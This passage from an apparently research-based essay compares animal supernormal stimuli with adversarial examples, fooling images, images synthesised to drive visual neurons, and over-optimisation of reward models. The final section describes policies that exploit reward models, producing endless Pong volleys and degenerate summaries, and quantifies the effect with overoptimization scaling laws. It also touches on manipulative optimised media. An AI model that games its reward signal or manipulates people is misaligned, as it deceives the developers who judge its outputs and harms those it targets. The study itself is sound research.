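This is additive summation, as in the dummy experiments, but here thousands of faint cues together lead the classifier to report an ostrich when there isn't one. A detector can therefore be exploited even if it uses many cues, although classifiers do neglect some important ones. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, found that standard classifiers of the time favoured an object's texture over its shape.

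A deep network is not a single weighted sum, so the explanation works only if its scores still change in nearly straight lines as the input changes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with a crude attack. They calculated which direction of change in each pixel would increase the network's error, then moved every pixel in that direction by the same amount. A step of 0.25 made a multi-layer network misclassify 89.4 per cent of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. When they varied the step size for one digit, the scores changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range, which would not happen if the errors occurred only in rare pockets of inputs.

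*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) studied networks made of many linear pieces joined together. It found that the path from a picture to its adversarial version crossed many of these pieces, more than a path in a random direction did. This refutes the assumption that the network is exactly linear around a picture, which is a serious objection to explaining adversarial examples as the sum of many small pushes. The explanation can still hold, though, because it requires only that most of the pushes keep working in the same direction from one piece to the next.

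### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used artificial images rather than photographs. They changed the images at random and kept whichever image gave the highest confidence for each category, repeating this for many generations. After fewer than 50 generations, a classifier of handwritten digits gave 99.99 per cent confidence to images that looked nothing like digits.

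Nguyen and colleagues found it harder to evolve images that a classifier trained on photographs would label with high confidence. The classifier was trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Images evolved one pixel at a time reached a median confidence of only 21.59 per cent after 20,000 generations. Images drawn by evolved formulas, which produce regular patterns, reached a median of 88.11 per cent in 5,000 generations.

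Many of the patterns contained recognisable pieces of the object. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white ground, and the "remote control" was a grid of buttons. The pieces were often repeated many times, and in many images removing some of the copies slightly lowered the network's confidence. This comes close to true exaggeration, since the image has more buttons than a real remote control and the extra ones strengthen the response. A detector that checked how the parts fit together would not respond this way. The nestling thrushes made such a check, at least for size, when they compared a dummy's head with its body.

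Fooling images lie far outside the training range and contain no baseball or remote control. It is harder to tell from these results whether they score higher than the best natural photograph. Their median confidence of 88.11 per cent is about what natural photographs get, and a score of 99.99 per cent leaves almost no room for a higher one. Kamo's acceptance rates for long-tailed birds had the same problem.

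Raw responses don't have this ceiling. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) divides a network unit's response to an artificial image by its response to the best image in ImageNet, and calls images with a ratio above 1 "super stimuli". This definition is almost identical to the second condition of the test. Researchers have since applied similar searches to brain cells and to models of the brain.

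Nguyen and colleagues also tried supplying the missing negative examples by retraining each classifier with the fooling images in a new category. They then evolved fresh images against it. The digit classifier was as easy to fool after 15 rounds as before. For the ImageNet classifier, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent.

The second result is less encouraging than it looks, because the retrained ImageNet network also classified 45 of 70 recognisable pictures as fooling images. It did so because people had made them with the same pattern-drawing method as the fooling images. The network had apparently learned to recognise that method's pictures, which would be little help against images made in another way.

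### Confidence far from the training data

Some inputs that fool a classifier can be found with hardly any search, unlike the images produced by evolutionary algorithms. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a very common type of network, making an input large enough almost always brings the network's confidence arbitrarily close to 100 per cent.

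These networks consist mainly of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, and otherwise passes on zero. The proof then goes as follows:

1. As long as the same units are on and the same units are off, each category's score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The inputs that share one such pattern form a region with flat sides, and there is a finite number of regions.
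2. Multiply every pixel by a number α and let α grow. The input moves in a straight line away from a black image. The regions have no dents, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since the number of regions is finite, the line must eventually enter one and stay there.
3. In that last region, each category's score is α times a fixed number, plus a constant. Unless two categories tie for the largest fixed number, the gap between the top score and every other score keeps growing with α.
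4. Confidence depends only on the gaps, so it approaches 100 per cent.

Suppose that in the last region "ostrich" scores 0.3α + 1 and "lorry" scores 0.1α + 2, so the gap is 0.2α − 1. Confidence in "ostrich" is then 31 per cent when α is 1, 73 per cent when it is 10 and 99.99 per cent when it is 50, although the picture has become no more like an ostrich. In the overlap model of animal recognition, the response similarly rises with the intensity of the stimulus until the receptors reach their limit.

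Pixel values are also limited, so the theorem does not strictly apply to pictures. Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and measured how much they had to multiply the pixel values for a classifier to reach 99.9 per cent confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. They then reduced every value above the maximum to the maximum, which made the images valid again. At least 98.7 per cent of these images were still classified with more than 95 per cent confidence.

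This example passes the three-part test more clearly than any so far. The scaled-up noise lies outside the training range and contains no object. The classifier will almost always assign higher confidence to some multiple of the noise than to the best natural photograph, unless the photograph already scores 100 per cent. The version with valid pixels is a weaker case, because it is not guaranteed to score higher than the photograph.

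Hein and colleagues also tested two ways of training with noise as a negative example. In one, the network had to be equally unsure of every category when it saw random noise. In the other, an algorithm first adjusted each noise image to raise the network's confidence, and the network then had to be unsure of the adjusted image. These are the average confidences for CIFAR-10:

| Training | Natural test photographs | Random noise | Noise adjusted to raise confidence |
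|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| With random noise | 94.6% | 10.0% | 98.5% |
| With adjusted noise | 94.8% | 10.0% | 11.2% |

With ten categories, 10 per cent confidence means that the network rates them all as equally likely. Training on random noise lowered the network's confidence on random noise but on almost nothing else. Training on adjusted noise worked much better and did not reduce accuracy on real photographs. Negative examples therefore seem to protect a detector best when an optimiser has chosen them to exploit it.

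Even this training could not remove the growth in confidence. The median factor for CIFAR-10 rose from 8.1 to 45.3, but for a similar dataset with 100 categories it stayed at 9.9. Further out, the network still has a last region where the gaps grow.

Radial basis function (RBF) units would remove the growth, because they respond most to one stored pattern and less to anything that differs from it, much as a drongo accepts eggs that match her own. Hein and colleagues proved that a network of these units has low confidence far from its training data. Goodfellow and colleagues found that small changes still made such a network misclassify 55.4 per cent of digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was only 1.2 per cent. However, RBF units generalise poorly, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deep versions to a low error. Linear units respond to every input in a certain direction,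 which lets them recognise unfamiliar examples but also makes them easy to exploit.

### Features that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of the faint cues in adversarial examples are real features of the data, not meaningless quirks of the network. They define a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number. If the label y is +1 for cats and −1 for everything else, the feature is useful when the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the most harmful small change to each image.

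Suppose that ear shape has an average score of 0.5 as evidence for the label "cat". If an attacker can reduce that score by only 0.1, ear shape remains a good cue. A faint fur pattern might have an average score of 0.3, but if an attacker can reduce that by 0.6, the pattern counts against the correct label. Ordinary training uses both features because both help to classify unaltered photographs.

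To find out whether fragile features predict anything, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels looked wrong to people. They altered photographs from CIFAR-10 very slightly, so that a network assigned all the pictures in each category to one other category, and relabelled them to match. Every cat might be labelled "dog", for example, while still looking like a cat. A new network trained only on these pictures classified 43.7 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly. When they chose the new category at random for each picture, the figure was 63.3 per cent. Guessing would give 10 per cent, and normal training gave 95.3 per cent.

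The lower figure is the stronger evidence because the visible features in that version consistently pointed to the wrong category. A network that relied on them would have done worse than guessing, so the trained network's success must have come from patterns that people did not notice and that also occur in natural photographs.

"Error" is therefore an awkward word for the network's use of these patterns, since training rewarded correct labels and the patterns predicted them. The mayfly's use of polarised light was once sound in the same way. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon, because people decide which changes to a picture should not matter. But a user searching for dogs still gets a cat. The altered photograph contains more of the pattern but no more of the animal, so this response is wrong even if the cue is usually reliable.

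Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that all adversarial examples work this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether altered pictures that fooled one network also fooled four more copies trained from different random starting points. A picture that also changes the copies' answers probably uses features of the data, while one that doesn't exploits a weakness of a single network, which the paper calls an adversarial bug. After small rotations, crops and similar changes, the network correctly labelled about 86 per cent of the pictures designed not to affect the copies, but still mislabelled about 95 per cent of ordinary adversarial examples.

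Very small changes to an image often exploited bugs, while larger ones mostly used features. The bugs resemble the unused responses of Enquist and Arak's simulated reactors, responses that drifted at random because nothing corrected them. An optimiser can find both, but only features give it a consistent direction to follow.

### Caricatures and peak shift

A caricature exaggerates whatever distinguishes one face from the average, so it is a more natural test of exaggeration than noise or fooling images. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018) used a network trained to identify faces from 5.7 million images of 58,020 people. They made three-dimensional models of 140 heads and moved each one towards or away from the average face. The versions ranged from 25 per cent of the face's natural difference from the average to 125 per cent,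 which was the caricature. The network turned each image into a list of 512 numbers, and the researchers compared the lists to see which faces it treated as similar.

The network identified people more accurately from caricatures than from their true faces. Two caricatures of the same person were on average about as similar as two true images of that person, but caricatures of different people were less similar than true images of different people. The benefit therefore came from moving each face away from other people's faces. Spence explained peak shift similarly, as a move away from S−.

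The parallel is limited because the experiment by Hill and colleagues could not have found a supernormal response. It measured similarity with a formula that compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their size, and by that formula nothing can resemble a face more than the face itself. A suitable test would keep the network's original output for a person it was trained on and measure that output for caricatures at 100, 125, 150 and 200 per cent. The network would have a supernormal response to that face if the output was highest for a caricature above 100 per cent and higher than for any natural photograph.

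Repeating Hanson's pigeon experiment with a network could test peak shift directly. The result would depend on how the network receives the colours. If wavelength arrives as a single number, the response may keep rising, whereas inputs modelled on an eye's receptors could produce a peak.

People become more confident when a picture's contrast and variability increase together, even if their accuracy stays the same. Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, reported a similar separation between confidence and accuracy in networks. This loosely resembles the animal experiments and fits the idea that a stronger stimulus can draw a stronger response without providing better evidence.

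Tsetse flies and many of their relatives are strongly attracted to blue objects, which are rare in nature, and people use blue traps to control them. In *Why are biting flies attracted to blue objects?* (2023), Santer, Akanyeti and colleagues calculated how 72 leaves and 72 samples of fur and feathers would stimulate a fly's five types of light receptor. They trained small networks to distinguish the animals from the leaves using only those signals. The networks did so mainly by comparing blue with green, and they commonly classified the blue trap fabrics as animals.

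Staddon's argument predicts this kind of mistake, because the training set contained leaves as negative examples but no blue objects other than animals. However, the networks chose only between "animal" and "leaf", so their answers don't show that a trap draws a stronger response than a cow, and the trap may be only a mimic.

### Robustness in 2026

The usual defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training. For each training photograph, an algorithm finds the small change that most increases the network's error, and the network then trains on the altered photograph with its correct label. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version to cut a digit classifier's error on adversarial examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. The classifier's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4 per cent.

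Later versions of adversarial training search harder for the worst change, but the problem remains unsolved. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports that an adversarially trained network classified 61.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Ilyas and colleagues had suggested filtering the fragile features out of the photographs and then training normally. In the 2026 experiments, a network trained this way classified only 2.0 per cent correctly under the same attack, apparently because the filtered photographs still contained fragile features.

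Adversarial training was especially good at removing bugs, but it failed when changes to an image became large enough to alter the features that predict its label. For CIFAR-10, this happened at about 32 steps per pixel, a size at which an attacker can change much more of what the picture shows.

The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo attacked adversarially trained networks with altered pictures, then showed the pictures to people for up to 0.8 seconds. The changes were less than a quarter of the typical difference between two ImageNet photographs, yet they changed what people reported seeing. Random changes of the same size had no effect on people. Adversarial training had apparently brought the cues the networks used closer to those people use, which made the networks useful for finding small changes that mislead people.

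Standard adversarial training covers only small changes to the training photographs. It gives no reason to expect a classifier to respond sensibly to exaggerated inputs far from them, where Hein and colleagues found that confidence still rises.

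## Images synthesised to drive real neurons, 2018 to 2026

A researcher can search for pictures that exploit a classifier by using the network's parameters to calculate how to change each pixel. Nobody has that information about a brain, but a cell in an animal's visual system is also a detector, and researchers usually measure its response in electrical pulses, or spikes, per second. In 2019, three research groups showed how to use an optimiser to create images that drive such cells.

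### Fitting a network to the cells

Walker and Sinz (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most*, worked with mice and with V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Their method had four steps:

1. Show an awake mouse 5,100 natural images for half a second each, and record the activity of more than 2,000 cells.
2. Overnight, train a neural network to predict how each cell responds to each image.
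3. Pick a cell and start from a random image. Use the network to calculate which change in each pixel would raise the predicted response, and repeat until the prediction stops rising.
4. On the following days, show the finished image to the same cell in the same mouse.

For each of 150 cells in one mouse, researchers compared the synthetic image with a natural patch matched in size, position and contrast. They searched 5,000 new photographs for the patch that should excite the cell most. The synthetic image drew the stronger response from 114 cells, and the difference was statistically significant for 52 of them. Another 11 cells responded significantly more to the natural patch. Chance alone would produce about four significant results in each direction, so a few cells probably did respond more to the natural patch.

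Because contrast was matched, the synthetic images did not draw stronger responses merely by being more intense, which would be the simplest kind of exaggeration. But the best natural patches looked very similar to the synthetic images, and the network predicted that, on average, two patches in 5,000 would draw more than three-quarters of the synthetic image's response. A larger search might have found natural patches that drew equally strong responses.

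Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo found a clearer effect in macaque monkeys. They recorded from V4, an area in the middle of the visual system, and used a network already trained to classify photographs. They showed the same images to the monkeys and the network, and fitted a model that predicted the response at each recording site, which may include more than one cell, from the activity of the network's units. They then searched for images that maximised the predicted response.

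Science News' *An AI used art to control monkeys’ brain cells* reports that, at 40 of 59 neural sites, the synthetic image drew a stronger response than any natural image tested. The responses were generally 39 per cent above the site's maximum for natural images. A harder test used images designed to excite one site and keep its neighbours quiet. These images isolated the target better than natural images did at 25 of 33 sites.

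The search succeeded even though the network was much less accurate for synthetic images (about 54 per cent) than for natural ones (nearly 90 per cent), according to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, reanalysed the recordings with 38 networks. One standard network predicted 85 per cent of the sites well for natural images but only 38 per cent for synthetic ones. Adversarially trained networks often did better on the synthetic images, but the most robust networks were not always the best.

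The network's prediction is a proxy for the cell's response, and the search leads to images for which that prediction is often wrong. Some of the predicted gain therefore does not occur in the cell. Only the last step, showing the image to the animal, can tell a weakness of the cell from one of the model.

### Letting the cell guide the search

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, avoided this problem by testing pictures directly on the cell instead of modelling it. They used a network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture, and began with 40 random textures. A monkey looked at each picture for a tenth of a second while an electrode recorded the cell's spikes. The ten pictures that drew the most spikes went into the next round unchanged, along with 30 new ones made by mixing and randomly altering the lists of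 numbers. A search ran for up to 250 rounds, which took one to three hours.

The recordings came from the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system where many cells respond to faces, bodies or places. Ponce and colleagues ran 46 searches in six monkeys, and the response to the synthetic pictures changed significantly in 45, almost always upwards. They compared each cell's strongest response to a synthetic picture with its strongest response to a natural one. The difference was significant in 25 searches, and in 24 of those the synthetic picture produced the stronger response. In the other, the site responded more to photographs of an animal caretaker in a mask and gown, by 3.7 per cent of its maximum.

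One cell responded more strongly to monkeys' faces and torsos than to anything else in a set of 2,550 natural images. Three searches for a synthetic image that would drive this cell each produced a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown patch with dark spots. These images drew a stronger response than the natural ones, but would not be mistaken for monkeys.

Ponce and colleagues suggest that such pictures lie on tuning axes that extend past anything the animal normally sees. A cell that helps to tell monkeys from other things may respond more the further an image lies in the monkey direction, even past the most monkey-like real monkey. This is very close to the overlap model of animal recognition. Not every feature works this way. Earlier studies had found that cells tuned to eye size respond poorly to an eye without the rest of the face, so an optimiser can't make up for a missing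 face by enlarging the eye.

Many of these pictures meet the first two conditions for exploiting a detector by exaggeration, at least compared with the natural images in the experiment. A few thousand photographs are a small sample of what a monkey sees in its life, so the best natural input may excite the cell more than any of them. Ponce and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on an artificial network, where most of the evolved pictures produced a stronger response than any of more than 1.4 million photographs. The last condition is hard to apply to a single cell because nobody knows exactly what its firing represents.

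Later work extended both the searches and the comparisons with natural images. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, one cell's responses guided two simultaneous searches, each using a different image-generating network. This helps show how much the image that most excites a cell depends on what the network can generate. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* combined synthesis with a large screening of existing images, and also looked for the images that excite a cell least. For mouse V1, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* drew its natural control images from more than 40 million patches.

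### The face area in a model of the brain

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied the same kind of search to whole areas of the human brain, but only in a model. The model, TRIBE v2, is a network that predicts brain scan results from video, estimating activity at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain. They optimised still images to raise the prediction for one area while lowering the average prediction everywhere else. Without the second requirement, the images tended to raise the predictions for many areas at once.

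One target was the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects. The images that emerged contained eyes, noses and jaws in varying arrangements. These are the predicted responses, on a scale where zero is the average level of activity:

| Image | Predicted response of the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
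| Optimised image | 0.339 |

The optimised image scored about four times as high as the photograph. The ratio depends on the baseline, and is 3.6 when measured from the response to noise. More importantly, the comparison used a single photograph, and another portrait might have scored much higher, so the result doesn't show that the optimised image beats the best natural face.

It also does not show that a real face area would respond this way, because nobody in the study looked at the image in a scanner. In the V4 experiments, predictions became much less accurate for synthetic images, which is good reason for caution. Bladon and Bent found signs of the same problem. A colour version scored 0.343, and they attribute part of that score to a fine tinted texture that does not make the picture look more like a face. The highest-scoring image was also not the clearest face the search produced.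 *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* synthesised images for a model of the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, and a high score in that model is also only a prediction.

### From cells to people's choices

A stronger response in one cell, or even in one brain area, need not change an animal's behaviour. The best evidence about behaviour comes from experiments in which people viewed adversarial examples.

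Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs to make ten networks misidentify them, for example by labelling a cat as a dog. They blurred the networks' input to imitate the eye, which sees less detail away from the centre of its gaze. No pixel changed by more than 32 steps on a 255-step scale, enough for a person to notice but not enough to turn the cat into a dog. Thirty-eight people saw pictures for about 70 milliseconds each, followed by flashing patterns, and chose between two labels.

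Altering a picture can cause errors simply by making it harder to see. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also tested photographs with the same alterations added upside down. These flipped alterations almost never fooled a network, and people made more mistakes with the upright ones. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels. They might have to choose "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane that had been altered so that networks classified it as a dog. People chose the networks' label more often than chance would predict.

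Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that the error rate, for what appear to be the same 38 people, was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the upside-down alterations. All ten networks misjudged every altered picture, because Elsayed and colleagues had kept only the pictures that fooled all ten. Two networks that had played no part in making the pictures are a fairer comparison with people, and they still did far worse, giving the wrong label 57 to 89 per cent of the time.

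Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of one photograph side by side and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat, even if the photograph showed something else. No pixel had changed by more than 16 steps. In three experiments with almost 400 people each, people picked the version the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance (50 per cent). The bias grew with the size of the change. In a talk about the work, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) put the bias at 2 to 3 per cent for changes of only two steps.

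Researchers disagree about how similarly people and networks interpret stranger pictures. Zhou and Firestone argued in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can reliably anticipate the labels machines give to images such as television static and collages of features. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that this agreement was weak and partly reflected educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When they controlled for the choice of images and labels, agreement fell to near chance. This objection is weaker against the side-by-side experiments, because both pictures came from the same photograph and differed only slightly.

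Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found that adversarially trained networks can be used to produce larger effects on people. Veerabadran and colleagues also describe a 2020 study by Yuan and colleagues that links cells to behaviour more directly. Yuan's group trained a network to match face-selective cells in monkeys, then used it to shift pictures towards another category, such as from a human face towards a monkey's. People and monkeys responded as predicted, but the changes to the pictures were obvious.

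### Why behaviour may not follow the cell

The 39 per cent increase in V4 activity and the shift of a few percentage points in people's choices measure different things. The V4 images could also take any form, whereas those shown to people had to stay close to a photograph. Part of the gap comes from what the images were optimised against. The V4 search used a model fitted to the cells it was meant to excite, while the pictures shown to people were optimised against artificial networks and affected people only as far as people and networks share the same weaknesses.

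A difference probably remains, because behaviour depends on many cells at once. Suppose a monkey decides whether it sees a face by averaging 100 cells, each of which fires 50 spikes a second at a real face. A synthetic image raises one cell to 70 but leaves the other 99 at 30. The average is then 30.4 instead of 50, so the image is much less convincing as a face, even though it excites one cell more than any face does.

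Averaging neural responses protects the animal only if the images are not optimised for the average. Ponce and colleagues also ran searches guided by the mean response of all the sites (up to 32) on an electrode array. In three monkeys, firing increased at 61, 93 and 99.5 per cent of the sites. Adversarial examples exploit a classifier's combined cues in the same way.

People can also correct a first impression. Elsayed and colleagues point out that the visual cortex has many more feedback connections than forward ones, while their networks had no feedback, and that a 70-millisecond display leaves people little time to use this feedback. People without a time limit generally recognised the altered pictures correctly. In the test with two wrong labels, the bias was significant in quick answers but not in slow ones. This fits the idea of later correction, although people may answer faster when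 an alteration works well on them. Extra time cannot be the whole explanation, because people in the side-by-side experiments showed a bias even though they could look for as long as they liked.

In those experiments, neither answer contradicted what the photograph showed. Veerabadran and colleagues argue that in ordinary viewing, an image's main content determines how people classify it and hides the alteration's influence. Suppose the evidence for "cat" leads the evidence for "dog" by 10 units. If an alteration adds 1 unit to "dog", the answer is still "cat". But if people must choose between two versions of the same picture, the 10-unit lead is common to both and cancels out, so the 1 unit can decide the choice.

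An exaggerated stimulus can affect behaviour, as it did when gull chicks pecked at a striped rod, but the experiments on cells cannot show whether the synthetic images would. Ponce's monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a point while the pictures appeared, so their behaviour did not show what they took the pictures to be. A direct test would be to train monkeys to report whether they see a face, evolve images for single face cells and for large groups of them, and record both the cells' firing and the monkeys' reports.

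The search could also score stimuli by the behaviour they produce. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of both the 2018 and the 2023 study, worries about "manipulative superstimuli", meaning video, sound and text generated for one person from that person's past responses online. The experiments with altered photographs do not test this, because no one's responses guided the alterations. Their small effects are therefore a poor guide to what an optimiser could achieve with feedback from the person being influenced.

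## Reward models under optimisation, 2017 to 2026

A policy in training gets feedback on everything it produces, usually from a reward model instead of a person. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that exploiting the reward model is then part of the policy's training objective. Even a weak policy can learn to do this, because training reinforces any change that raises the score, whether or not the answers get better.

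### From Pong to summaries

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned to predict their choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, while the policy learned to raise the predicted reward. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

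The comparisons normally continued as the policy changed, but in one variation they all came from the beginning of training. On Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the policy then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played endless volleys. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, presumably because the early clips contained too few long volleys to show that an endless one earns no reward.

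In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues hired people to compare summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on the comparisons, then optimised several language models against it to different degrees. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with their preferences.

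The most heavily optimised summaries all sounded alike. In the summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics, a "28yo dude stubbornly postponees" the hobby. Others also contained "stubbornly" and "???", and ended with "pls halp". The summaries still conveyed the gist of the posts.

These summaries nearly pass the three-part test for exploitation by exaggeration. They are unlike anything an ordinary policy or person would write, and people rated them poorly. But the results are averages, so they don't show that any one summary outscored the best one in the training comparisons.

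### Why the score keeps rising

In a typical reward model, all layers but the final one turn an answer s into a list of numbers, its features h(s). The final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to give the reward, r(s) = w·h(s).

Suppose that the features are fixed, the weights start at zero, and there is only one comparison, in which a judge preferred answer A to answer B. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out what each step of gradient training does to such a model. The link with the overlap model of animal recognition follows from their result:

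1. Training tries to raise P, the predicted probability that the judge prefers A.
2. Each step adds ηg(h(A) − h(B)) to the weights. Here η is the step size and g is 1 − P, the probability that the model still gives to the wrong choice.
3. Both η and g are always positive. Since the weights started at zero, after any number of steps they equal c(h(A) − h(B)), where c is a positive number.
4. The reward for any answer is therefore r(s) = c(h(s)·h(A) − h(s)·h(B)).

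The expression in brackets is the overlap score d(s), with the preferred answer as S+ and the rejected one as S−. Apart from the constant c, this reward model is the one Ghirlanda and Enquist proposed for animals, so its reward also rises in a straight line from B through A and beyond.

For example, let the features be the number of reasons an answer gives and the number of errors it contains. A has three reasons and one error, and B has one reason and two errors. A minus B is (2, −1), so the reward is c × (2 × reasons − errors). A scores 5c and B scores 0. An answer with ten reasons and five errors scores 15c, although a careful judge might prefer A. Further training increases c, which widens the gaps between scores but does not change their order.

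With many comparisons, each one contributes its own overlap score:

r(s) = c₁d₁(s) + c₂d₂(s) + ...

Training takes larger steps on comparisons that the model predicts badly, so those comparisons get larger constants. If some weights can fit every comparison, very long training settles on the direction of the smallest weights that score every preferred answer at least one point above the rejected one. That direction depends only on the pairs whose scores are closest.

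More comparisons can change the weights, but they can't make a weighted sum peak at a middle value of any feature. If judges sometimes reject the answer with more reasons, the weight on the number of reasons shrinks, perhaps to zero or below. But the model can't learn that five reasons are better than both two and ten unless the network supplies a feature that peaks at about five. Spence's theory of peak shift assumed bell-shaped curves of this kind.

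Developers usually train the whole network, including the part that produces the features. One small step still changes the reward for s by ηg times the overlap of s with A minus its overlap with B, but here the overlap is between gradients, which are lists of how much each parameter affects an answer's reward. Because the gradients change as the network learns, the steps need not add up to a straight line, and the reward could level off beyond A, peak or rise faster. Razin and colleagues found that networks with all their parameters in training behaved much as the fixed-feature analysis predicts. However, their experiments tested which unfamiliar answers a model ranks correctly, not how its score changes far beyond the preferred answers.

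### Measuring the damage with a gold reward

Because people cannot judge every answer at every stage of optimisation, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges. They treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Then they optimised policies against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

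They tried both best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, and reinforcement learning, which trains the policy itself. To compare amounts of optimisation, they used the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one. It is the average, over the answers the new policy writes, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each has become. For best-of-n, it depends only on n:

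KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

If a policy gave only the top 1/n of the original policy's answers, each of those answers would be n times as likely, and the policy's KL divergence from the original would be ln n nats. Picking the best of n samples gives a divergence up to one nat lower, because the best sample sometimes falls below the top 1/n. For the best of 16, the divergence is about 1.8 nats.

The gold reward first rose and then fell under both methods. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence (no relation to the overlap score d(s)), Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gain in gold reward:

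- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

In each curve, α determines how much the policy gains from early optimisation, and β determines how quickly the losses build up. The square root makes sense for best-of-n because the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. The gain therefore grows roughly in proportion to d at first.

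With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve gives:

| d | KL in nats | n | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 148 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. Few developers would generate the 24 million answers to one question needed to reach zero, so best-of-n is unlikely to erase the whole gain. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, its gain peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats and returns to zero at about 55. The gymnastics summary came from a policy about 250 nats from the original.

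Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. They chose it after trying several others, and its slope is infinite at zero, so it can't be right for very small amounts of optimisation.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the policy could be optimised further before the gold reward fell. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times brought no improvement.

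The size of the policy had little effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. With only two sizes compared, this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold-standard score. At equal proxy scores, the two methods gave much more similar results, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold-standard score.

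The curves are averages over many questions, and results for single questions are much less regular. One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, at −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was a pothole, at 0.55. The gold model is itself a reward model and can make mistakes, such as scoring the pothole above the sponge. Its labels had none of the mistakes that human judges make, and it may share errors with proxies built on the same family of language models.

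### Noise or exaggeration

Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects equally for gold reward and for noise, so each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average. Under these assumptions, more optimisation never lowers the average gold reward.

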